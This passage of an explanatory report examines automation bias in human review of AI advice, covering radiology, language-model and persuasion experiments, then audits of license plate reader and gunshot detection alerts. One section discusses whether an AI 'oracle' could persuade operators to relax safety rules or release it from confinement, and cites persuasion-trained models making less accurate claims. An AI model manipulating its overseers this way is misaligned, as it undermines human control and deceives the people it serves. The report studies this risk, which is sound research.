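| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group, with more than 15 years of practice on average, chose the wrong category in over half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how these radiologists would have done alone, and some of the 12 cases may have been difficult without any advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures do not describe a product in use. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which should have made the radiologists more suspicious of the system than they would be of one that rarely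 fails.

A smaller study of brain scans did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined scans on which the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3 percent of these scans as unremarkable without the software and only 23.3 percent with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3 percent as unremarkable both times. Experience may therefore protect people better in some tasks than in others, though each figure comes from only 30 readings.

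### What people miss when the machine is silent

A system that reports only what it finds also influences people when it reports nothing. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from Britain's public breast screening program to examine 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The readers had a median of 14 years of experience. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the product had missed.

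The typical reader found 71 percent of those 14 cancers without AI but only 39 percent with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked around these images slightly less with AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That change is probably too small to explain the whole loss, so readers may also have seen the same spots but judged them less suspicious because the software had not marked them.

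The effect of false alarms was the opposite of that in the aneurysm study. On 14 healthy mammograms that the product had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 percent without AI to 39 percent with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy mammogram on which the product had put three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, but only two did with AI. One possible reason is that a low score reassured readers whom a plain warning would have alarmed. The readers always worked without AI first, so familiarity with the task may also have helped.

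Such losses can occur even when AI helps on average. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and told the two groups apart better with AI than without it. The losses fall on patients whose cancers the software misses. A gun detector could create the same problem if staff watch the cameras less carefully after a school installs it.

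### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the results are mostly evidence about systems that only report.

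The meta-analysis expresses each difference as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the scores' typical spread (the standard deviation). A negative value means the combination did worse than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
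| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI advice than without it, but not as well as the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. How the combination compared depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy, the AI reached 73 percent, and together they reached 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55 percent, the AI again reached 73 percent, and together they reached 69 percent.

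Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In the hotel experiment, people's changes made the AI's answers worse overall. If this pattern holds, human review becomes a less useful filter once AI is better than people at a task, even though people still do better with the AI than without it.

The type of task mattered too. Compared with the better of the person or the machine working alone, the combination had a *g* of −0.27 when choosing among fixed options and +0.19 when creating text or images, though the second figure was not by itself clearly different from zero. Reviewing an alert is a choice among fixed options. But these averages usually count every error equally. A reviewer who wrongly cancels several minor alerts but prevents one stop at gunpoint could lower the average accuracy and still be worth having.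 The reviewer may also have evidence that the machine lacks, such as a phone call from the school.

### Language models as advisers

Most of these experiments used software that gave a label or a score, but a language model also gives reasons, in fluent and confident prose. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond to this in three experiments with 1,372 participants and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

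In the first experiment, people could consult the model whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each with a short explanation. People without the model solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when its answer was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on about half of the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time. Access to the model raised people's confidence by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.

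A reviewer who is unsure should be able to say so and pass the case to someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice affects how readily people admit they don't know. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered obscure questions about films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong.

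In one experiment, people without AI declined 44 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for people who could ask for its advice. In another, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale while the share of correct answers fell from 28 to 10 percent. The advice had much the same effect when it appeared unrequested, as a police alert does, with the share who declined falling from 35 to 1 percent.

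Physicians also did worse with flawed advice from a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received GPT-4o's normal recommendations on six cases and scored 84.9 percent. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3 percent. The difference on those three cases was probably about twice as large as the overall difference, since the other three contained no planted errors.

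These results extend the earlier findings to language models, and there is no sign in them that fluent explanations make errors easier to catch. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial without planted errors that also fits the meta-analysis. In it, 70 American clinicians scored 75 percent with ordinary resources and 82 or 85 percent with a customized GPT-4, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 90 percent according to the abstract and 87 percent according to the results section, and neither combination differed significantly from it. The AIraised the clinicians' scores considerably, but the trial provides no evidence that their review improved on its answers.

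Newer models make fewer mistakes of the kind used in these experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered many of the film questions correctly, though all three failed the hardest one. People using better models will have fewer errors to catch, but they will not necessarily catch a larger share of them.

### What helps people reject wrong advice

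*Confirmation bias* (2025) concluded from two studies of human judges that reviewers are difficult to help when they know that an AI is usually right. Some remedies also help much more than others. The table compares how often people followed wrong advice with and without each of four remedies.

| Remedy | Source | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for correct answers plus immediate feedback | Shaw and Nave | 80.0% | 57.7% |
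| Heatmaps showing where the AI found something | AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Making one's own judgment first | AuntMinnieEurope | 36.1% | 33.9% |
| Unlimited time instead of 30 seconds | Shaw and Nave | 72.3% | 74.6% |

Shaw and Nave paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. People then became better at telling right advice from wrong, rejecting more of the wrong advice and following slightly more of the right advice. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot show which mattered more. Marcoccia and colleagues tried money alone, with a gain or loss of 10 cents per answer. In one of their experiments, this raised the share of people with AI advice who declined to answer from 2 to 8 percent. Among people who had the same stakes but no AI, 41 percent declined.

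Paying reviewers is only a rough substitute for holding them accountable for their decisions. Dratsch says in the radiological society's press release that a sense of accountability can reduce automation bias, but the mammogram experiment did not measure this. Feedback may be harder to provide than accountability, because a reviewer who cancels a gun alert may never learn whether the gun was real.

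In a study led by the radiologist Filippo Pesapane in Milan, six radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The researchers had shifted 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category. The share of wrong recommendations that the radiologists followed halved when heatmaps were added, but the heatmaps always came in the last round, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

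Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations across their much larger set of experiments. The two results may be compatible, because *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A heatmap shows the radiologist where to look, whereas a plausible paragraph can be as hard to check as the original question is to answer. Explanations that give evidence for and against an answer, or show similar past cases, also did well in the experiments covered by *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*. However, two of the experiments that addressed automation bias had only 10 and 16 participants.

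*Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Newer medical results are less encouraging. In Milan, radiologists who had already recorded their own reading still changed to the wrong category about a third of the time. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between clinicians who saw the AI's answer first and those who saw it second, but those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on final diagnoses and next steps.

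In that trial, the clinician's answer also tended to influence the AI's when the clinician entered it first, even though the AI had been instructed to analyze the case independently. A first judgment is probably more useful if nobody can revise it. Howard and colleagues suggest that a third party could combine the examiner's independent decision with the algorithm's, an approach that has improved accuracy in face matching.

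Displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. Low scores in the British mammogram study may have helped readers dismiss false alarms, but the study did not compare marks with and without scores. A confidence score is of little use if the system is confident when it is wrong.

**Time.** The 30-second limit in Shaw and Nave's experiment did not make people follow more wrong advice, but it made them worse at replacing it with the right answer. With the limit, they rejected the wrong advice and found the right answer in only 6.2 percent of cases, about 12 percentage points lower than without it. In another 13.8 percent, they rejected the advice but gave a different wrong answer. For an alert, where "no gun" is the only alternative to "gun", rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. The face-matching result, in which time pressure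 did increase reliance, may therefore be a better guide to alerts.

### Whether answers alone can change minds

The label in the face-matching experiment influenced people although nobody had designed it to persuade them. Armstrong and others feared an oracle that deliberately chooses its answers for their effect on the reader. Political persuasion experiments test part of this concern by instructing language models to change people's opinions through text alone.

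The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with 76,977 people. Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 percent. These methods had a larger effect than making the model larger or adapting its messages to the individual.

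The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made the models more persuasive did so by getting them to present more information quickly and strategically, but also made their claims less accurate. Training a system for its effect on people can thus reduce its accuracy, even if it only supplies information. This supports the reasoning behind the counterfactual oracle, which earns no reward for what its readers do.

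*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven newer models in two survey experiments on two issues. The models changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. Calls to action were associated with larger changes in attitude, while explicit sources and numbers were not. This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' emphasis on information, but it is a correlation, so it does not show what would happen if a model left the facts out.

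Survey participants may shift their views on a tax without much thought because nothing depends on it, whereas an operator who releases an oracle breaks a known rule and may have to get past colleagues. The models were also told to persuade, so the experiments measure how well models can persuade, not whether an oracle would try. On the other hand, participants deal with the model only briefly, while an operator might consult an oracle every day for years.

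The models in these experiments could also make many claims, which a short alert or a low-bandwidth oracle cannot. But keeping the output short does not remove automation bias, since a two-word label on a pair of faces changed people's judgment.

### Lasting influence over an operator

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomized experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed. Those who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident after the AI was removed. Immediate feedback reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

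Shaw and Nave cite research by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggesting that doctors who regularly rely on AI recommendations during endoscopy can become worse at diagnosis without them. This loss of skill is a practical form of the dependence discussed in the debate over oracles.

A system's influence can also decline as people gain experience with it. Shaw and Nave mention earlier findings that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using automation altogether. If a gun detector keeps flagging umbrellas, the staff who review its alerts may soon disregard them, even when it detects a real gun. They would trust a system for longer if its errors were rare or hard to notice.

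None of these experiments tested whether months of reliable answers would lead a trained operator to relax a safety rule at the system's suggestion. A direct test would give professional operators a long task and a written rule, then compare a model trained to get the rule relaxed with one trained only for accuracy. So far, the evidence that people accept wrong answers is much stronger than the evidence that an oracle could persuade people to release it from confinement.

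## Audits of license plate reader alerts

The experiments on human review measured how often test participants accept a machine's errors. A few American cities have counted how often license plate readers sent police wrong alerts, and some recorded what officers did next.

### From passing car to alert

*Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, describes how Los Angeles police officers are alerted to a match with the hot list, the list of wanted plates. About 1,500 of the department's cars carry a camera that scans plates whenever the car is switched on. A match appears on the same car's computer, so no reviewer or dispatcher sees it before the officers do. The alert does not immediately show why the plate is on the list, so officers have to look up the reason, which could be a theft, another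 crime or a missing person.

The Los Angeles hot list draws on three databases. Police agencies throughout California add plates to the state's database, where an entry stays until the agency that made it removes it. The other two are the LAPD's list, where manual entries expire after three days, and the county sheriff's list, where manual entries never expire automatically. LAPD staff work around the clock to add and remove entries for stolen vehicles that their department has identified, but they do not handle other agencies' entries.

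Three different errors can send police after the wrong car:

- The software misreads the plate, for example by taking a 7 for a 2, and the misread number happens to be on the list.
- The software reads the plate correctly, but the list is out of date because nobody removed the car after its owner got it back.
- The software finds what police asked for, but they misunderstand what the match means.

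The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026) gives an example of the third error. San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo connected with an attempted carjacking but had no plate number. Flock Safety's software found a red Alfa Romeo that had been five miles away at the time of the crime. Officers arrested all three people in it, and one spent nearly a month in jail.

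Officers in San Diego needed to find out where the car had been, and neither looking at the plate nor calling the agency that listed the car would have helped.

Database errors and police errors can also combine. In 2026, Joel Feder, an editor at the car website The Drive, was testing a Range Rover with the plate 34 10 DTM. A police officer in California had entered a stolen plate in the national database as 34 DTM, leaving out part of the number. Flock Safety's cameras in Minnesota matched the incomplete entry to Feder's car, and local police did not act on the extra 10 in the photograph. Four officers surrounded him and his wife in a parking lot. The company, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), says police want alerts for partial matches because part of a plate is sometimes all they have. It trains officers to compare the full plate themselves.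 The software therefore worked as its customers had asked, and its design relied on the officers to notice the difference.

### What the Los Angeles inspector general found

The inspector general, Matthew Barragan, reviewed alerts from August and September 2025. The LAPD's cameras read plates 210,568,103 times in those two months, but Barragan could trace outcomes only for the cameras inside police cars, which the company Axon supplies. Those cameras produced 50,183 alerts on 5,911 different plates. Many alerts were duplicates because several police cars at the same scene would each scan the same plate.

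| Outcome recorded or identified | Number |
|---|---|
| No action taken | 4,575 |
| Recorded action did not match what happened | 1,182 |
| Plate matched, but vehicle not stolen | 161 |
| Stolen vehicle recovered | 337 |
| Stolen plate found on a vehicle not reported stolen | 24 |
| Stop that led to an arrest | 68 |
| Pursuit | 9 |

These categories overlap, and the first four alone add up to 6,255, more than the number of plates. Officers could choose only one outcome from a menu, and the software recorded "no action taken" if they chose nothing. Officers from several cars also recorded different outcomes for the same incident. Barragan warns that the data are not a complete or accurate measure of what officers did.

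An alert with no recorded action may still have been correct, since officers may have been handling another incident or unable to turn around safely. Officers left most alerts alone, which shows that they do not automatically act on whatever the software reports, but the number of alerts they left alone does not show whether they chose the right ones.

The 68 stops led to 74 arrests, mostly on charges of stealing a vehicle or taking one without consent. Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 of them, which typically means calling for backup and a helicopter, drawing their weapons, taking cover behind their own cars and ordering everyone out. All nine pursuits ended in arrests. In one, officers used force to bring a suspect to the ground, and in another, the suspect's car was damaged when its underside hit the road.

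Barragan's office watched body-camera video only for stops that ended in an arrest. The review therefore describes how officers treated people they arrested, but not what happened to the drivers of the 161 vehicles that turned out not to be stolen.

### Where the 32 percent figure comes from

News reports soon gave the system an error rate of 32.3 percent. They divided the 161 alerts for vehicles that were not stolen by the total of those alerts and the 337 recoveries:

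161 / (161 + 337) = 161 / 498 = 32.3 percent.

News reports imply a positive predictive value, or share of alerts that were correct, of 68 percent. This counts only alerts where officers recorded either a recovery or a vehicle that was not stolen. The true value could be well above or below 68 percent because another 4,575 alerts had no recorded action, and any of them could have been right or wrong. The 161 known errors equal only 2.7 percent of the 5,911 plates, but that figure is too low if any of the unresolved alerts were also wrong.

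Barragan's calculation also leaves out the alerts that officers rejected because the software had the wrong character or state. Officers had confirmed that the plate in each of the 161 alerts matched the list, so the 32 percent mainly measures how outdated the list was. An audit of the cameras' reading accuracy could give a very different figure.

Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* attributes the errors to Flock Safety, but the alerts came from Axon's cameras. LAPD staff search Axon's plate data through Flock Safety's software, which may explain the confusion.

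Some reports also incorrectly described the 161 alerts as traffic stops. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* states that police pulled over 161 people, as does the futurism.com article excerpted in Slashdot's *How Accurate Are Flock's AI-Powered License-Reading Cameras?* Barragan wrote only that later investigation found the vehicles had not been stolen. Some officers may have learned this during a stop at gunpoint, and others from a database query or by checking a parked car. A page from Los Angeles City Council District 13 correctly describes the 161 cases as alerts.

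LAPD policy already required officers to try to verify an alert before an investigative stop. 404 Media reports that officers often skip this step, but the review does not count how often. Even an officer who follows the policy could stop the car's rightful owner, because a second query may return the same outdated record. In its response, the department blamed other jurisdictions or vehicle owners for being slow to clear plates from the list. If that is correct, faster updates would prevent more of these errors than greater care by officers would.

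The LAPD stopped using Flock Safety's services in July 2026, just after the review appeared. According to MyNewsLA's *LA Police Commission to Consider Suspending Automated License Plate Readers* (2026), it did so because of concern about how the company used the data, not because of the error rate. The police were soon negotiating a new contract. In October, the city council delayed a separate agreement with Axon for hundreds of plate readers until it was satisfied with the safeguards, as Jany (2026) reports in *LAPD's ALPR Pilot Program Put On Hold by City Council*. Barragan had also recommended a standard record of every stop that begins with an alert. Such a record would show how many drivers in cases like the 161 were stopped, and how.

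### Oak Park's wrongful stops

In Oak Park, a suburb of Chicago, police reported their stops to a citizens' oversight committee every month. *May 2024 Flock Analysis*, by the committee's chair (Barnhart, 2024), covers the 21 months from August 2022 to April 2024. Eight cameras scanned more than 5 million plates, and the alerts led to 37 stops. Police made 32 of those stops because a car was listed as stolen. In 15 of the 32 (47 percent), the listing was wrong because the state's records were out of date.

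Unlike the Los Angeles figure, this one counts only stops, so each of the 15 errors affected a driver. Because the number of stops is small, the underlying error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 64 percent, if the stops are treated as a random sample. Barnhart wrote the memo to explain why the committee's majority wanted to cancel the contract, but the counts came from the police.

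A mostly accurate hot list can produce many wrong alerts if the cars listed in error pass cameras more often than the stolen ones. Suppose that a list has 1,000 cars and 50 of the entries are outdated. The owners of those 50 cars drive to work and back, each passing cameras four times a day, which produces 200 wrong alerts a day. The other 950 cars really are stolen, but thieves have hidden many of them, taken them apart or changed their plates, so cameras read each listed plate only once every five days on average. That produces 190 correct alerts a day, so more than half of all alerts are wrong even though 95 percent of the list is accurate.

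All the drivers and passengers in the cars that police stopped in error were Black, except in one case where the race was unknown. Black drivers accounted for 76 percent of all 37 stops. The cameras do not record a driver's race, so the disparity could come from where the cameras are, whose cars are on the list, or which alerts officers choose to pursue. Barnhart notes that officers can also look up information about a car's owner before a stop. The figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

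Oak Park officers also ignored alerts, making no stops based on them in the first four months of 2024. In April alone, the cameras sent alerts for 140 stolen cars, 15 vehicles linked to felonies and 13 missing persons. The police blamed a shortage of officers. Making no stops protected drivers from being pulled over because of outdated records, but it also meant that nobody stopped the cars linked to missing people. The village ended its contract for the cameras in August 2025.

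### Roseville's misreads and the base rate

Misreads were the main problem in Roseville, a California city near Sacramento. The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts that Flock Safety's cameras had sent in 2023 and 2024 about stolen cars and vehicles linked to felonies. The software had misread the plate in 1,011 of them, or 71 percent. The other 416 were correct matches.

The police counted errors among alerts, not among all the plates the cameras read. The headline of Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town* misreported the result as the cameras reading only 29 percent of plates correctly. When wanted cars are rare, as in the earlier example of a town with 20 of them, the share of alerts that are wrong can be much higher than the share of plates that are misread. A similar calculation shows how misreads alone can make most alerts wrong.

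Suppose that a million cars pass a city's cameras and 100 of them are wanted. The software reads 95 percent of plates correctly.

1. It correctly reads the plates of 95 wanted cars and sends 95 correct alerts.
2. It misreads 5 percent of the other 999,900 plates, or about 50,000.
3. Most of these misreadings match nothing on the hot list. If one in 250 does match, the software sends about 200 wrong alerts.

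In total, 200 of the 295 alerts (68 percent) are wrong, which is close to Roseville's figure. Yet the system has sent no alert for 99.98 percent of the cars that should not trigger one.

The errors affected some drivers more than others. A misread that occurs once in thousands of cars on average can affect the same driver every week. Business Insider's investigation, excerpted by Slashdot, describes a man whose license plate had a 9 that the software kept reading as an 8. By the summer of 2024, a Sacramento police officer had counted six false alerts for the man's car. The man said he would remove his plate cover, but there was another false alert. A dispatch supervisor in Roseville wrote that staff had memorized the plate.

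Flock Safety said Roseville's setup was unusual. The city wanted cameras that photographed only the backs of vehicles, to avoid recording faces. According to Carscoops, the cameras were also older than usual and stood higher and farther from the traffic than the company recommends. These conditions make the 71 percent figure a poor estimate for other cities. The company also said performance had improved significantly, but the police disputed this.

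### Why Roseville's errors did not lead to stops

The Roseville Police Department says that none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. Its procedure puts several checks between the alert and the driver:

1. A dispatcher compares the photographed plate with the one on the hot list.
2. The dispatcher contacts the agency that listed the plate and asks whether it still wants the car.
3. Officers look for the car and compare its plate with the listed one.
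4. An officer reads the plate number aloud to the dispatcher.
5. Officers may stop the car only after confirming that it is still connected with an active criminal violation.

In the example with 95 correct and 200 wrong alerts, if a dispatcher cancels 95 percent of the wrong alerts and none of the correct ones, 10 wrong alerts remain. The positive predictive value rises from 32 to 90 percent before an officer looks for the car. This check is easy because the photograph usually shows the software's mistake. Roseville's dispatchers had also seen so many mistakes that they probably had little automation bias.

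The only evidence for this result is the department's own count, which includes only misreads. Some of the 416 correct matches may have involved outdated entries, which could have led to wrongful stops that the count doesn't include. Calling the agency that listed a car should catch more outdated entries than querying the database, but only if the agency knows the owner has recovered the car.

Roseville could make these checks partly because it received only about two such alerts a day. Oakland's plate readers produced 1,099,837 hot-list alerts in 2025, according to Carscoops (2026), or about one every 29 seconds. More than 620,000 concerned stolen plates. Officers could not keep up and reportedly switched off the stolen-vehicle alerts. A department with that many alerts has to hire many more reviewers, send fewer alerts or let officers act with less checking. Human review that works well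 in a small city may therefore not be feasible in a larger one that uses the same software.

### Flock Safety's reply

Garrett Langley, Flock Safety's chief executive, answered some of the criticism in an interview with Feder, published in The Drive as *Flock's CEO Finally Faced Me After My Wrongful Stop*. He mainly blamed the FBI's national database of wanted vehicles. Other agencies cannot delete a wrong entry from it, and its entries do not expire as those on Flock Safety's local lists must.

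Langley proposed letting any police department challenge an entry. If the agency that made the entry didn't defend it within a day or a week, the system would delete it. He also suggested that entries should expire after a week or a month unless police renew them. These changes would address Oak Park's problem, but a short limit would also remove entries for cars that are still missing if a busy department forgets to renew them.

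Flock Safety currently lets a police department suppress alerts for an entry it knows is wrong, but only in that department's area. Plymouth, Minnesota, could stop further alerts about Feder's test car, while officers in Minneapolis could still receive them. Langley defends this as leaving local decisions to local police, though a driver who clears up the mistake in one town can still trigger alerts in the next.

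Langley said the software sends an alert only when it has very high confidence in every character. If its confidence were 99 percent for most of a plate but only 80 percent for the last letter, it would store the image without sending an alert. He declined to give the threshold. This safeguard does not catch misreads made with high confidence, such as a 9 read as an 8. It also does not prevent mistaken alerts when the plate is read correctly but the list is wrong, or when the matching rule accepts part of a plate.

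Langley also said that officers question fewer than one alert in a million. At that rate, Oakland's officers would have questioned about one alert in 2025. Both this rate and the company's published figure of nine in a million depend on officers reporting their doubts. Langley's rate is hard to reconcile with Roseville's 1,011 misreads unless the software has improved enormously or most corrections by officers never enter the company's statistics.

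The company's accuracy figures also measure different things, with one counting characters and another counting whole plates. According to Business Insider, Flock Safety says its cameras read more than 96 percent of characters correctly in optimal conditions. If errors were independent, 96 percent accuracy would mean that only about 75 percent of seven-character plates were read entirely correctly. But errors cluster on dirty or partly hidden plates, so the actual share should be higher. The Institute for Justice cites a company claim of 93 percent accuracy for whole plates, and calculates that this would mean over a billion inaccurate readings a month. Most of those would not match a hot list, so they would never reach an officer.

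### The Institute for Justice's tally

Most cities publish no error counts, so the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers, searched news reports and court records. It found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which errors involving fixed plate readers led police to stop, detain or arrest innocent people. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at people before realizing the mistake. The page with this count also has a longer list of 36 incidents, including later ones such as a stop in Brookfield, Wisconsin. Guns appear in 17 of the 36 short descriptions, though the others may omit this detail.

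The gunpoint share does not measure how likely officers are to draw their guns after a false alert, because a family held at gunpoint is much more likely to make the news or sue than a driver whom police release after two minutes. For the same reason, the total number of wrongful stops is probably much higher than the tally suggests. The tally also leaves out cameras mounted on police cars, so it would not include stops based on the Los Angeles alerts that Barragan studied. One of its 36 entries is Roseville's set of 1,427 alerts, and none of the misreads in that set led to a stop.

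The law firm attributes about one-third of the cases to machine error, as in Sherwood, Arkansas, where a camera misread a digit. The rest began with human error, such as wrong information in the system or a misunderstanding of what the software had found. These categories describe only how each case began. A typical misread case also involved human error, because officers failed to compare the plate with the alert. In many of the other cases, the software spread a person's mistake to every camera on the network.

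The four longest detentions on the list, from 12 to 30 days, came from investigations in which police linked the wrong car or driver to an incident. Investigators generally have more time to check than a patrol officer who receives an alert about a passing car. The extra time is therefore not enough to prevent mistakes if police treat a similar-looking vehicle as proof.

### Recovered cars and solved crimes

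The benefits of plate readers matter to a city deciding how many wrong alerts to accept. The Richmond Police Department (2025) in California credits its Flock Safety system with more than 272 arrests and 258 recovered vehicles since April 2023, and says the system helped identify a suspect or a vehicle in more than 889 cases. Langley says that police using Flock's system solved just over a million crimes in a year. These figures are for cases in which the cameras played a part, including some that police would have solved anyway.

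*Estimating the Crime Prevention Effects of License Plate Readers* describes an early randomized experiment in Mesa, Arizona, in which a special police unit searched for stolen cars either with plate readers or by checking plates manually. It reports that the readers found more matches but did not deter theft. The readers used in Mesa were older and much less widespread than today's networks.

Estimates of how much the cameras help solve or reduce crime depend heavily on the method. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process* reviews a study from Charlotte, North Carolina, where police solved more car thefts and robberies in the areas with the most cameras. After the researchers accounted for differences between cases, the improvement was no longer distinguishable from chance. In Atlantic City, New Jersey, shootings, car thefts and property crime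 fell after the camera network expanded, but another crime-fighting program had begun in the same month.

The broadest evidence is a 2026 working paper in which Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams followed 216 police agencies that installed their first cameras at different times. They report in City Journal that vehicle thefts fell by about 11 percent in the year after installation, compared with agencies without the cameras. According to the Reason Foundation, they found no significant effect on other property crime and did not examine violent crime.

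The share of thefts that police solved also rose. Works in Progress puts the increase at 15.9 percent in relative terms, which would raise the national rate from 8.2 to 9.5 percent. But the rise began before the cameras arrived, so they may not have caused it. Police recovered stolen cars about seven hours sooner on average, but did not recover a measurably larger share of them. Some of the 337 vehicles recovered in Los Angeles would therefore probably have been found without an alert.

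If the estimate for theft is right, a city with 1,000 car thefts a year would prevent about 110 of them. To weigh that benefit against the harm, the city would also need to know how many innocent drivers its officers stopped because of an alert, and how many of those stops were made at gunpoint.

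## Audits and field studies of gunshot detection alerts

Officers can check a license plate alert against the plate on the car, but a gunshot alert concerns a sound that has already ended, so they often cannot tell whether it was correct even after searching the scene. City audits of gunshot detection have therefore left its accuracy uncertain, although they show more clearly what the alerts lead police to do.

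### From a bang to a patrol car

The best-known system is ShotSpotter, which the company SoundThinking sells to American cities. Microphones on buildings and streetlights record loud bangs, and software works out where each one came from, mainly by comparing when the sound reached different microphones. Sound travels about 343 meters per second. If one microphone records a bang half a second before another, the source is about 170 meters closer to the first. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the bang came from a point where the curves cross. For each pair of microphones at positions *a* and *b*, which record the bang at times *t*<sub>a</sub> and *t*<sub>b</sub>, the source *x* satisfies

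|*x* − *a*| − |*x* − *b*| = 343 × (*t*<sub>a</sub> − *t*<sub>b</sub>).

In *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), the Chicago Office of Inspector General describes how a sound became a police response in that city:

1. Software flags a sound that resembles gunfire.
2. An employee at the vendor's review center listens to the recording and either dismisses it or confirms it as probable gunfire.
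3. A confirmed alert appears in an app that police analysts, the city's dispatch center and officers with department phones can all see.
4. An analyst reports the alert to the dispatch center.
5. A dispatcher sends officers, with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress.
6. The officers search for victims, suspects and evidence such as shell casings.

Human reviewers screen the sounds that a gunshot detection system picks up before the police are alerted, whereas the Los Angeles plate readers have no such reviewer. In *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024), the New York City Comptroller found that reviewers dismiss most of the sounds they receive, and that alerts reached the police an average of 43 seconds after the sound. But an alert doesn't require a 911 call, so there may be no witness for a dispatcher to question.

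### What Chicago police found

The Chicago inspector general examined 50,176 alerts that sent officers to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent. Another 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding them raises the share to 10.9 percent. Of the alerts with a recorded outcome, 70.5 percent were coded as "other police service", a catch-all category.

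Only 1,056 alerts, or 2.1 percent, matched a report of an investigatory stop, in which police briefly detain someone they suspect of a crime. Officers stopped 1,740 people after these alerts. They patted someone down in 825 of the 1,056 cases and recovered a gun in 152. The true number of stops is higher, because officers sometimes filed stops under a different event number and may not have documented others.

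The inspector general's staff looked for the missing stops by searching officers' written accounts for mentions of ShotSpotter, and found 1,366 more reports. They read a sample of 72. In 13, officers were responding to a particular alert. In another 10, officers cited how often alerts occurred in the area as a reason for the stop or for what they did during it. If the sample is typical, officers cited alert frequency this way in about 190 of the 1,366 reports, though a sample this small leaves a wide margin of error.

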